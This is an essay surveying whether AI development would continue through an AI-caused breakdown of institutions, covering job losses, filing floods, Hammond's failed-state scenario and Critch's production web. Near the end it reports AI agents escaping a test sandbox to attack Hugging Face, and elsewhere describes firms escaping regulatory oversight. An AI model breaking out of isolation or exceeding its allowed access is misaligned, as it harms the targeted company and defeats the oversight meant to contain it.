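# Whether technological development would continue through a severe collapse of society and institutions caused by AI

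## What collapse and continued progress mean, and how AI could cause a collapse

Artificial intelligence (AI) could damage the society that produces it, and writers who take that possibility seriously disagree about whether its development would then continue. Some expect companies to go on building more capable systems while courts, governments, labour markets and public trust break down. Others think that advanced technology cannot keep developing without a society to fund, supply and protect it, or that the public would force a halt before the damage went that far. The disagreement matters for policy because a government has little reason to plan for controlling AI development during a depression unless it expects development to continue through one.

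In this debate, an AI developer is a company or state body that trains the most capable AI systems. Training means running huge amounts of data through a system until it performs well. It requires compute, which is the chips and running time used to train and operate AI systems. Most leading developers are private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They depend on chip makers and power supplies, and their customers need incomes to buy from them.

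Part of the disagreement comes from two loose words, "collapse" and "continue". Each covers several different things.

### Grades of breakdown and kinds of progress

An institution is a lasting set of rules together with the bodies that apply them, such as courts, tax offices, universities, banks or a free press. Scholars often separate the rules from the bodies. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) use "institution" for the shared norms of a field such as medicine or education, and "organisation" for the hospitals and schools that put those norms into practice. Both matter to what happens to a technology, because a chip supplier cannot rely on a contract law that no judge applies.

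Breakdown comes in grades:

| Grade | What fails | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional erosion | Institutions still exist but increasingly fail at their tasks: cases take years, inspectors stop inspecting | Markets, tax collection, policing, power, trade |
| Economic crisis | Jobs, spending, credit and investment fall steeply | Government, factories, power plants |
| State failure | A government can no longer enforce law, collect taxes or keep order over most of its territory | Private trade, local authorities, imports |
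| Industrial collapse | Large-scale production, power grids and long-distance trade, as well as government | Small workshops, surviving tools, books and skills |

A society can experience some of these without the others, and in any order. For example, a country can suffer a deep economic crisis while its courts still work well. It also matters whether the breakdown affects one country or most of the world, because a failed state can import what it no longer makes only if another country still makes it. The most extreme case is what the philosopher William MacAskill calls a catastrophic setback, a catastrophe that returns civilisation to the technological level of at least 100 years earlier.

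A collapse can be severe without being permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reserves the term "irreversible civilizational collapse" for a permanent loss of the capacity to preserve or restore a viable human future. A state can fail, and even industry can collapse, without meeting that definition.

"Continue" has at least four meanings. Frontier progress means developing capabilities that nobody had before. Production at scale means factories keep making existing devices in volume. Adoption means more people take up existing technology, wherever it comes from. Retention of knowledge means somebody still knows how to make and repair things, even if nobody is making them.

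Combining the four grades of collapse with the four meanings of continued progress gives sixteen questions, and their answers can differ. After Somalia's national government fell in 1991, Somalis took up mobile phones in large numbers, but nobody there was inventing new phone technology or manufacturing handsets at scale. This is evidence that people can keep adopting technology after a state fails, but it doesn't tell us whether frontier progress would continue, which is the subject of most of the debate over AI.

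Frontier progress might also continue only in a protected enclave, which is a research or industrial programme that somebody keeps funded, supplied and guarded while the society around it breaks down. The enclave could keep producing new capabilities even if nobody outside could buy or use them.

### Institutions support developers and restrain them

Institutions have supporting functions that AI developers need and restraining functions that can slow or stop those developers. The supporting functions are enforcing contracts, channelling capital, training specialists, and protecting property and trade. The restraining functions are regulating, taxing, suing, inspecting, and banning.

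The same institution often both supports and restrains AI developers. A commercial court that enforces a developer's contract for chips may also hear a copyright suit against it, like the one the New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. If the court becomes very slow, both cases stall. The developer loses something every month it waits for the court to make a supplier deliver, but it loses very little while it waits for a ruling on whether it may go on doing what it already does.

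The effect of a breakdown on AI development depends on which functions fail first. If inspectors and regulators have more work than they can handle while banks, police and power companies keep operating, developers have more freedom than before and keep most of the services they rely on. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond has described a future of roughly this kind, in which governments fail while AI development continues. If credit markets freeze while regulators are still working, developers face the same restraints as before with far less money. An observer could fairly call either case "institutional collapse", so readers learn almost nothing about AI from a forecast that uses the phrase without specifying which functions have failed.

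### Four routes from AI to breakdown

The most familiar way AI could cause a collapse is through job losses. Wages pay for most of what people buy, and most firms depend on that spending to survive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and that payments for labour have stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. If AI takes over a large share of paid work, households lose income and spend less, firms sell less and shed more workers, and governments collect less tax. A scenario from the research firm Citrini describes a similar spiral.

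The damage here affects supporting functions first, because lenders and investors pull back and customers cut their orders. Restraining functions last longer, and a public that blames AI for its troubles may want more of them. Falling tax revenue eventually weakens both. This isn't inevitable, because an economy in which AI does a lot of useful work would also produce more, and a government could tax the gains and pay them out. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would happen by default and say the necessary redistribution would be unprecedented.

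AI could also cause a collapse by flooding institutions with more documents than they can process. Courts, benefit offices, patent examiners and regulators have always relied on the fact that writing to them takes effort. A complaint, an appeal or a comment on a draft rule takes hours to write, which keeps the number manageable. An AI system can write the same document in seconds, but an official must still read it. Delays grow, and anyone who wants a delay can easily cause one by filing more. Hartzog and Silbey list the general danger that AI can operate at a scale that overwhelms the resources of the systems it affects.

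Restraining functions fail first on this route, because regulation, inspection and litigation all depend on officials working through documents case by case. Contract enforcement suffers later and less, since two companies that distrust the public courts can agree in advance on a private arbitrator. Public bodies can defend themselves by charging fees, limiting filings, or using AI to do the reading. Hartzog and Silbey disagree with their critics about whether using AI this way rescues an institution or erodes its ability to function. Some of the extra filings would be valid claims from people who could never afford a lawyer, which makes the flood harder to condemn, but officials would still have to process them.

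People can also lose the ability to tell what is true and whom to believe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a future in which nobody can easily distinguish synthetic documents, recordings and messages from real ones. This affects private life as well as public debate, because a fabricated message can convincingly imitate a friend or colleague. People may lose expertise too, if they hand skilled work to machines and stop practising it.

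Here too, restraints on dangerous technology and on governments weaken early. A regulator who wants to ban a dangerous system needs evidence that judges and legislators will accept, and voters can hold a government to account only if they can learn roughly what it did. Of the functions that support technological development, the training of specialists is most at risk, but its loss would take years to affect development because people who already have the skills keep them for the rest of their careers.

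Attacks on infrastructure work in the reverse order, damaging the physical and financial supports of AI development before laws and regulators. A strike on power grids, communications or payment systems disrupts those supports within hours, and data centres can't train models without power. Laws and regulators would survive at first, and a frightened government might claim emergency powers over developers that it never had before. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, attackers assemble networks of hijacked household devices and use AI to direct them against national power grids.

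*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a Windows on Theory essay whose writer has ties to OpenAI and Harvard, argues that AI will end up helping cyber defenders more than attackers. Software is insecure partly because programmers' time is expensive and companies spend it on new features, so cheap coding removes that reason for leaving faults unfixed. Hospitals and city halls that cannot afford security staff could have AI agents install patches and watch their networks around the clock. The writer concedes that attackers may adopt the tools sooner. A breakdown could therefore still happen in the short run, because defenders' long-run advantage would not protect a grid operator attacked before then.

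The routes can also combine. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if essential institutions come to depend on shared models or infrastructure, their failures may become correlated. A court, a tax office and a power company have historically failed for different reasons and at different times. If all three run on one company's model, one fault could affect them all at once.

### The argument that AI destroys civic institutions

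Hartzog and Silbey make the broadest claim about the damage. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", by which they mainly mean the rule of law, universities, the press and democratic life. In their view, AI does this harm even when it works properly and people use it as its makers intended.

They first argue that to survive, an institution needs a purpose, roles arranged in a hierarchy, accumulated expertise, some independence from outside pressure, and people inside and outside it who believe in its mission. Most importantly, it must be able to change without losing that belief. Their example is the March of Dimes, an American charity that began by fighting polio and turned to birth defects and infant mortality after the vaccine succeeded.

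Next they borrow the idea of an affordance, a property of an object that suggests how to use it, as a coffee mug's shape suggests lifting it to the mouth. They argue that AI systems have affordances that weaken institutions in three ways. First, people hand over tasks that require skill and judgement, so they lose their own skills, and their colleagues spend time repairing the AI's mistakes. Second, people automate decisions, which removes the moments when subordinates might have objected or superiors might have had to give reasons. Third, people turn to AI instead of each other, so the institution loses the solidarity and argument it needs to adapt. They argue that an institution begins to decay as soon as an organisation within it deploys AI.

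Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson have proposed that bureaucracies adopt AI only where lines of human accountability are clear, staff can check that the system works, and its use does not harm legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey know of such hopes for better design but answer that these guardrails rarely hold when people are in a hurry or want to make money. Their argument depends heavily on this claim, which is more about human weakness than about software. Without it, the argument would show only that careless use of AI is harmful.

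Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, made the most pointed reply. In an abstract that Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reprints, he asks what Hartzog and Silbey are comparing AI with, since they seem to measure it against courts, universities and newspapers as these ought to work. Real ones are slow, expensive and often work badly, and AI might fix some of those faults. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both articles for the legal site Jotwell in April 2026, repeats Perlman's best example: for someone who cannot afford a lawyer, the alternative to imperfect help from AI is usually no help.

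Horwitz himself finds that reply "somewhat beside the point", since Hartzog and Silbey care about how institutions hold together and not only about what they deliver. But he also objects that the contempt for hierarchy and institutional roles that they blame on AI existed before it, and he calls AI "an accelerant, poured over a house that's already on fire".

Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, admires Hartzog and Silbey's article but wants the word "generative" in its title, because the critique fits present systems and not every possible AI. He is right about future designs, although Hartzog and Silbey explicitly include facial recognition and automated content moderation, which are not generative. In *Scaling Laws*, an interview for the site Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discuss the gap between the article's sweeping diagnosis and its modest remedies,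 as well as tools built for particular institutions instead of general-purpose ones. If such tools would work, the term "death sentence" is too strong.

Perlman's objection seems to me to undermine the certainty of the claim but not the mechanisms behind it. A court with a five-year backlog can still lose the habit of giving reasons for its decisions. However, the mechanisms describe institutional erosion, and state failure would require further steps, such as a collapse in tax revenue or the loss of control over territory. As Sienicki and Sienicki warn, evidence for one step in a path to catastrophe does not automatically support the rest.

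Hartzog and Silbey's argument concerns current systems, so it does not depend on further AI progress. Even if every developer stopped training new models, the erosion they describe would continue wherever people kept using existing ones.

### The accumulative hypothesis and the "perfect storm"

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, partly explains how erosion could lead to collapse. She observes that most writing about existential risk from AI describes a decisive event in which a superintelligent system escapes control and abruptly causes disaster. She also proposes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms build up, "gradually weakening systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She compares this to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to a significant effect.

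She treats the world as a set of linked systems, chiefly economic, political and military. A small disturbance spreads through the links, other disturbances amplify it, and past some threshold the whole set changes state. The systems can recover before that, but each recovery may leave them a little more brittle.

Her thought experiment, "the perfect storm MISTER", is named after the problems it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. She sets it in 2040, by which time automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025 and far fewer new jobs have appeared. Universal basic income has failed because of political constraints and corporate resistance to the taxes it needs. The richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American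 and a Chinese bloc with separate technology and finance.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. Years of fabricated news have left people unwilling to believe anyone who tries to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail under conditions their makers never planned for. Governments are too busy with problems at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

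Kasirzadeh addresses the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or ruling out recovery. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that harm spreads fast, but weaker evidence that it would be permanent, because supply chains and economies recovered. She also addresses the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, answering that the complexity is real and that researchers should monitor and simulate it. Until they do, her figures for 2040 are illustrations, and she does not present them as forecasts.

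Her story could support either view of whether progress continues through a breakdown. For some fifteen years, technology advances and AI spreads into everything while institutions decay, which suggests that progress can continue. The trigger then knocks out electricity, which AI development depends on, and this suggests the opposite.

The Windows on Theory essay describes a similar outcome, which it calls a "hot mess". It guesses that if the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across the board) turns out badly, a combination of causes will be responsible. In one outline, job losses turn the public against AI and slow the building of data centres. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the American government panics and keeps new models from the public. Frontier AI survives only inside the laboratories and the security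 services, where work on it intensifies in a secret race with China until one side considers striking first. Up to that point, no power grid has failed, and frontier progress has continued in secret while public adoption has stalled.

### Disempowerment without breakdown

Gradual disempowerment is very different from collapse. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear, nothing has to break down. Institutions may keep working, perhaps better than ever, but stop serving people.

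They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems openly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also need people, which the authors think matters more. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers has to keep them educated and reasonably content, and even autocrats need some acquiescence. If AI can do the work, that pressure disappears. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to care what its citizens want, and companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money changing laws and opinions in their favour.

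In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even prosperous while their share of economic power shrinks towards nothing. In the harsher one, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities even though the economy appears rich, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and because it is no longer profitable to maintain the supply chains that feed them.

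Throughout, GDP may grow and technology may advance rapidly, because developers would still have enforceable contracts, plentiful capital and reliable power. Asking whether progress would survive a collapse therefore misses this danger, since no collapse occurs. Mass unemployment and unresponsive government could be signs of approaching state failure or features of a stable order that no longer depends on most of its population, so an observer could mistake one for the other. The difference is whether the institutions still perform their tasks for anybody.

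### What researchers have measured by late 2026

No one has traced a country's collapse to AI, so the question of what would happen to technology during such a collapse is hypothetical. The evidence so far concerns early damage from some of the processes that could lead to one.

The best data are about jobs. The August revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of American workers through June 2026. The study, which the same economists summarise in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), finds no displacement across the economy as a whole. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in occupations highly exposed to AI is about 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15 per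 cent. Since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, employment in this age group has fallen by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones.

Employers mostly reduced employment by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising, especially among experienced workers, in occupations where people use AI to complement their own work.

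Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they cannot yet determine definitively whether AI caused the gap. It persists when they leave out technology firms and when they control for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, part of it appeared before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain.

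Others doubt that AI explains the weak job market for recent graduates. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and he suspects remote work is the cause. OPB also cites a New York Fed analysis that found that firms are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen over three years among young people without degrees, whose jobs are considerably less exposed to AI. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 is also not catastrophic, at a little over 5 per cent according to Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026).

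Even if AI accounts for the whole gap, these figures describe a hard start for one age group in some occupations, which is far from an economic crisis. They may matter more for the supply of expertise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers have lost ground in jobs built on codified knowledge, which textbooks can teach, while experienced workers have gained in jobs built on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and mentoring. Today's experienced workers got their tacit knowledge by being hired young. If firms stop hiring beginners, the resulting shortage of experts will not show up in employment statistics for ten or twenty years. It would affect AI developers too, since they recruit from the same pool as everyone else.

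The case that AI has already seriously damaged courts, peer review and public trust still rests mainly on argument and example. Changes in trust are the hardest to interpret. Horwitz describes polls in which public confidence in institutions has fallen year after year, and he traces the weakening of institutional authority to well before ChatGPT, citing the revolt of New York Times reporters against their paper's opinion editor in 2020. Another bad poll in 2027 would be consistent with both Hartzog and Silbey's account and a decline that would have happened without AI.

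## The view that AI development would continue while governments fail

The fullest statement of this view is the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays by the policy analyst Samuel Hammond. Leviathan was Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep the peace, and Hammond expects AI to leave most of America without one. In his scenario, the economy booms while the state fails, and he expects private researchers to keep working towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

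### Why cheaper dealings could weaken a government

Hammond starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that every exchange has costs besides the price. These transaction costs come from finding somebody to deal with, agreeing on terms, and checking that the other side keeps them. A company hires staff instead of contracting out each task when contractors would be too hard to monitor. In an earlier essay of the series, Hammond applies the same reasoning to governments. Neighbours could in principle bargain with a factory over its smoke, but thousands of them would never manage to negotiate, so a government taxes the smoke instead. If AI makes searching, bargaining and monitoring easy, people can privately arrange many things that once needed a government.

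Hammond's example is the taxi trade. Cities used to license taxis to guarantee their quality. Ride-hailing apps offered ratings, tracking and automatic pricing instead, and by his figures taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent in five years. Competing companies now do much of the supervising that a public commission used to do.

Cheap monitoring could just as easily enlarge the state. Hammond cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that railways and telegraphs helped the American federal bureaucracy grow between 1817 and 1905 by letting politicians monitor distant officials. He gives two reasons to expect the opposite from AI: companies adopt it faster than governments do, and the American constitution bars the government from its most intrusive uses. For example, if a camera could detect lies almost perfectly, the Fifth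 Amendment would still let a defendant refuse the test, but an employer could secretly use it on everyone in the building. Laws against doing so would be nearly impossible to enforce. Both reasons apply mainly to liberal states. Hammond notes that China tightened its control of the internet after watching the Arab Spring.

### Hammond's scenario, from 2024 to about 2045

Hammond calls this the default future, meaning what happens if the American government changes little or not at all. He offers it as informed speculation to help with planning.

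Between 2024 and 2027, AI systems produce most of what appears on the internet, and people no longer share an account of events. News companies and Hollywood turn against AI. Businesses automate paperwork and compliance, which affects jobs much as corporate downsizing did in the late 1990s. A few weakly autonomous AI systems leak onto the internet and infect computers, and countries rush to nationalise computing and telecommunications.

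In Hammond's scenario, developers can build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029, a date from a forecast by the research group Epoch AI. The first models cost too much for most uses. As they get cheaper, a model can learn an office job by watching a worker do it, so employers no longer need a long project to install it. Many knowledge jobs disappear. The best-paid people direct large teams of AIs, while many others work under constant monitoring or depend on personal connections. The stock market booms. Automated lobbying floods Congress with emails and with calls in the accents of members' own districts, and lawmakers respond with emergency proposals that don't pass. The federal government does start to require safety tests for the most powerful models, and those models prove easy to control.

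Government institutions fail between 2032 and 2035. Regulators cannot track all the new economic activity, and some agencies receive so many filings that they stop working. The Food and Drug Administration falls behind on reviewing new drugs, so patients buy them on grey markets and states pass laws to get around the agency. Tax revenue falls because income moves from wages to capital and AI accountants make everyone's returns too complicated for the tax office to audit. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, so companies take their disputes to private arbitration, where an AI judge can read all the evidence and rule in an afternoon. Consumers come to trust AI underwriters and rating platforms more than government safety inspectors.

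Capable general-purpose robots arrive between 2036 and 2039. Economic growth, already above 5 per cent a year, speeds up further. Families leave public schools for AI tutors and private boarding schools, and neighbourhoods buy drones and link their doorbell cameras into surveillance networks. The federal government hands more of its work to companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, until it does little except manage contracts.

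In Hammond's scenario, many cities give up their charters after 2040 and reorganise as company towns that pay for security out of land rents. Checkpoints scan cars for contraband, and sensors test the sewage for engineered germs. Beyond the city limits, militias and drug cartels prey on rural holdouts. Hammond says America would be a failed state "but for its archipelago of micro-jurisdictions", some of which flourish. The army deals almost entirely with domestic threats. The government's safety rules for AI have broken down because very powerful computers are now common, and private infrastructure companies decide who may run a new system.

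In Hammond's scenario, by about 2045 the engineers of Solano County, California, live in a private free city with a fusion-powered computer that has billions of times the computing power of all human brains combined. They have just finished their first large training run. They want to switch on the new model even though they know it may be dangerous, and Hammond asks who is going to stop them.

Hammond concludes that the order of AI risks matters. Smaller harms, such as an overloaded tax office, come earlier and weaken the institutions that people would need against larger ones, such as a machine that might kill everyone. He therefore thinks the two should not be dealt with separately. A government that wanted to inspect the Solano computer would need competent inspectors and a court that could issue an order in time, and by 2045 it has neither.

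### Other routes to the same place

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) treats this scenario as one of two dangers. It uses the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. Outside the corridor is either a despotic Leviathan, a state that overpowers society, or an absent Leviathan, a state too weak to keep order, provide services or protect rights. AGI could push a free country out of the corridor in either direction, and it leads to the absent Leviathan if private groups and individuals adopt AGI faster than the government does.

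Bullock and colleagues give examples of AI both weakening and strengthening government. Billions of AI agents acting for their users would generate more activity than officials could follow, and people could use AI to build financial structures that no auditor understands. But AI could also help auditors. The IRS audits poor claimants of one tax credit unusually often, partly because their returns are simple enough for its current software, and Bullock and colleagues expect better systems to handle the complicated returns of the rich. This is the opposite of what happens to the IRS in Hammond's scenario.

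How much AI helps a government agency depends largely on whether the agency can act on what the software finds. Bullock and colleagues cite a field trial in which a model flagged fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still responded late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up. Better AI would not have fixed that problem, which supports Hammond's pessimism about slow governments.

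Acemoglu and Robinson's example of an absent Leviathan is the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which looks very little like Hammond's America. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) scores countries on the power of their state and their society. In Congo both are weak, at about 3.2 each, compared with 5.7 for the state and 6.4 for society in Colombia. Hammond's scenario combines a state like Congo's with some of the strongest companies in the world, so the standard cases of state failure are a poor guide to how such a country would behave.

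Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), of the University of Oxford, explores an unlikely but extreme outcome in which AGI concentrates the world economy, breaks democratic institutions and causes human productivity to collapse. The nearest precedent he finds is the devastation of indigenous societies by colonialism. The colonisers' institutions survived and their technology kept advancing, while the institutions of the people they conquered fell apart.

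*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which regulation fails without any government having to collapse. Companies adopt software that can do a manager's job, and those that refuse fall behind. Highly automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Regulators cannot work out how the firms produce so much, because the firms pay each other in digital currencies that leave no trail a human can follow. Lawsuits also fail, because antitrust cases depend on showing harm to consumers and the firms are selling people plenty of cheap goods.

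In one version of the story, governments demand detailed reports from the firms and their banks. Some countries relax the rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or fall far behind. When people ask governments to shut down the whole system, governments would have to fight a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them to do it. The firms eventually use up resources that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

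Critch varies who loses control first, whether managers, engineers or banks, to show that the ending stays the same. Competition to produce drives the story, and stopping one company would only make room for another. One objection is that if each firm's software obeyed its owners, they could tell it to stop. Critch has replied that boards would gradually give up checking their software because the checks made them slower than their rivals, even if every board wanted all of them to slow down. On this account, the disaster is a failure to reach an agreement, and companies and governments might still reach one.

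The series *AI as a Civilizational Risk*, published on the discussion forum LessWrong, predicts a much earlier collapse and blames narrow AI (systems built for one purpose). Its main example is the software that decides what people see on social media. Social networks do well when users stay, unlike search engines, which do well when users find what they want and leave. The series argues that optimising for attention spreads divisive material and weakens social cohesion, roughly the degree to which people act as if other people's interests mattered to them. The fourteenth-century historian Ibn Khaldun had earlier attributed the fall of empires to a loss of cohesion.

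The writer estimates a 31 per cent chance that the United States or large parts of the West will collapse by 2033, defining collapse as hyperinflation, civil war, or a fall in average life expectancy below 65. Hyperinflation accounts for nearly all of this risk, as the writer gives civil war about a 5 per cent chance and the fall in life expectancy about 3 per cent. The estimate rises to 92 per cent by 2070, even if nobody develops AGI, provided that narrow AI keeps growing more powerful without correction.

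These numbers are one person's judgement, based on limited historical evidence. The series gives many examples of high inflation around the end of empires, but we can't learn from them how often high inflation occurs without a collapse. The British pound, for example, lost 90 per cent of its value between 1950 and 1982, yet Britain had working courts, factories and elections throughout.

The series then links collapse to a later AI catastrophe, arguing that a declining society becomes less competent when it would need all its competence to handle AGI safely. The writer puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests) at more than 35 per cent by 2070 if somebody builds AGI. This is close to Hammond's argument about the order of risks, but the series' version requires somebody to build AGI after the currency has become worthless or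 a civil war has begun, which would be far harder than during Hammond's boom.

### The argument in four premises

Hammond and Critch describe different futures, but the case for continued development can be put as a single argument:

1. AI developers need only a few kinds of input, chiefly chips, power, skilled staff, money and physical protection.
2. Private suppliers can provide all of these.
3. Restraining functions fail before supporting functions.
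4. Rivalry gives somebody a reason to carry on.

If all four premises are true, developers keep working while governments fail, and they face fewer limits than before.

One premise of this view is that AI development needs few inputs. This seems to me true of a developer's direct purchases but false of the supply chains behind them. A developer may deal directly with only a handful of suppliers, but each of those has suppliers of its own, often in other countries. The inputs are also needed in enormous quantities. Bullock and colleagues cite an Epoch AI analysis that found that training runs 10,000 times larger than those of the time would probably be feasible by 2030. Power and chip manufacturing were the tightest limits, and such growth could attract hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Even in Hammond's scenario, companies around 2030 cannot build data centres fast enough, although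 the American state still works at that stage. Anyone with access to a data centre's accounts could test the premise by listing what it buys and tracing where it comes from.

Hammond points out that people already accept private rule in places such as casinos and homeowners' associations, and that companies have reputations and contracts to keep them honest. But private services today rely on the state. A company obeys an arbitrator partly because a court would enforce the ruling, and a security firm protects its customers partly because the police would arrest guards who robbed them.

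Hammond gave up his teenage anarchism because of this objection. He concluded that a patchwork of small, voluntary jurisdictions would be vulnerable to conquest, and that their inhabitants would have to merge with neighbours, harmonise laws and sign treaties until they had rebuilt the state. He allows that dramatic technological change might alter this, and his scenario assumes that it does, at least for a while. Part of the premise can be tested now, by looking at how well private arbitration and private power supply work and whether developers could make their own chips, but nobody can test in advance whether rival security companies would stay peaceful in a rich country with no government.

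In Hammond's scenario, Congress becomes ineffective first. Regulators, tax auditors and courts follow within a few years, then public schools and local services. The army still exists at the end. A flood of AI-written documents would produce roughly this order, because it would first hurt the parts of government that impose restraints.

However, a government that can no longer regulate an industry may still be able to close a building, because seizing a data centre takes far fewer people than answering a million complaints. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that American law already appears adequate for taking control of AGI as a military and national security technology, and that informal steering by officials is relatively easy and can grow as AGI approaches. Hammond himself warns that governments will be tempted to clamp down "in a totalitarian fashion"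 once they see AI as a threat to their sovereignty. He asks who would stop the Solano engineers, and the army is an obvious candidate, since his America of 2045 still has one. The engineers would be safe from it only if it were uninterested, too busy, or dependent on their technology.

The tax step is also doubtful. Output would be soaring, so the government would have plenty to tax if it could write a simple enough law, such as one taxing land or computing instead of wages. The country would then be closer to gradual disempowerment than to state failure.

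The premise that AI development would continue while governments fail is empirical, and whether it holds depends on what causes the breakdown. It is much less plausible in a shrinking economy like the one in Citrini's scenario, where developers could lose their funding before governments fail.

This view assumes that rivalry would keep AI development going. Critch gives the best support for this premise, because in his story even a cautious government loosens its rules when its neighbours do. But rivals sometimes agree to hold back, and Critch acknowledges that there have been races to raise standards as well as to lower them. A collapse could also remove the rivals or leave the winner without customers.

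In Hammond's ending, the engineers are motivated by pride, curiosity and a calculation that the expected benefits are worth the risk, rather than by rivalry. The more serious rivals in his 2040s are strong states, which use AI to conquer failed neighbours. A weak country that housed the world's most powerful computer would be an attractive target, and a conqueror would probably continue the research. The premise that companies and countries would still compete after a disaster is only partly empirical. Researchers can observe how hard they compete today, but whether they would continue depends on choices that a small number of people have not yet made.

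### What the scenario assumes, and its first steps so far

Hammond's scenario depends on several technologies arriving by the 2040s. Fusion, solar and advanced geothermal plants supply cheap energy locally, and robots do the physical work, so a region can make most of what it once imported. Without these technologies, the Solano engineers would need parts from other countries, and therefore ports, shipping and payment systems that governments protect. Hammond also assumes that shortages of data and compute keep the first AGI systems from quickly becoming superintelligent. If they became superintelligent around 2030, the dangerous stage would begin while the government was still fairly strong.

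In Hammond's scenario, robots become capable between 2036 and 2039, before the worst of the state failure, which comes after 2040. If American institutions failed in 2030 instead, developers would still depend on foreign factories and human workers. The scenario therefore makes a much better case for progress through a slow collapse in a growing economy than through a sudden one.

By October 2026, most of the period he assigned to the first steps had passed, with mixed results. His prediction that most content would be synthetic is hard to check, because nobody can reliably separate machine writing from human writing across the internet. He was right to expect a fight with the news business, as the New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI shows. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no economy-wide job displacement, so the effect on jobs has been milder than his comparison with the 1990s suggests.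 The rush to nationalise computing that he predicted has not extended to the leading American developers, which are still private companies.

His prediction about escaped AI systems has come closer to the truth. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR (August 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Hammond had imagined malware spreading from computer to computer, but these agents attacked one company from inside a developer's test. None of these early steps requires a regulator, court or tax office to fail. Hammond places those failures between 2032 and 2035, so events up to 2026 provide very little evidence of whether he has the order right.

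## The view that advanced technology needs a working society

Hammond's engineers keep working because private suppliers provide what they need without a functioning government. The opposing view is that a collapse would destroy frontier technology too, because only a large and well-organised society can produce it. Most of the theory behind this view predates the debate over AI and comes from archaeologists, economists and anthropologists who studied how technology depends on the number of people who work on it, pay for it and teach it to one another. Their theories imply that decline could take anywhere from a few years to several thousand, so it matters which theory applies to AI.

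### Complexity and its costs

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter set out the best-known theory of societal collapse in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He uses "complexity" to mean, roughly, how many specialised jobs, ranks and organisations a society has, and how much it does to coordinate them. He defines collapse as a rapid, substantial loss of that complexity.

Tainter argues that societies become more complex to solve problems. A kingdom that is short of water digs canals and appoints officials to manage them. If its neighbours attack, it raises an army and then sets up a tax office to pay the soldiers. All of this takes labour and energy, which the kingdom must keep supplying after the original problem has passed. People tend to try the easiest and most effective solutions first, so later ones take more effort and achieve less. Eventually extra effort brings almost no benefit,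 and the society has little in reserve when a drought or an invasion comes. Its members may also find that they get so little for their taxes that they would be better off without the state. Tainter applied this reasoning to the western Roman Empire, among other cases.

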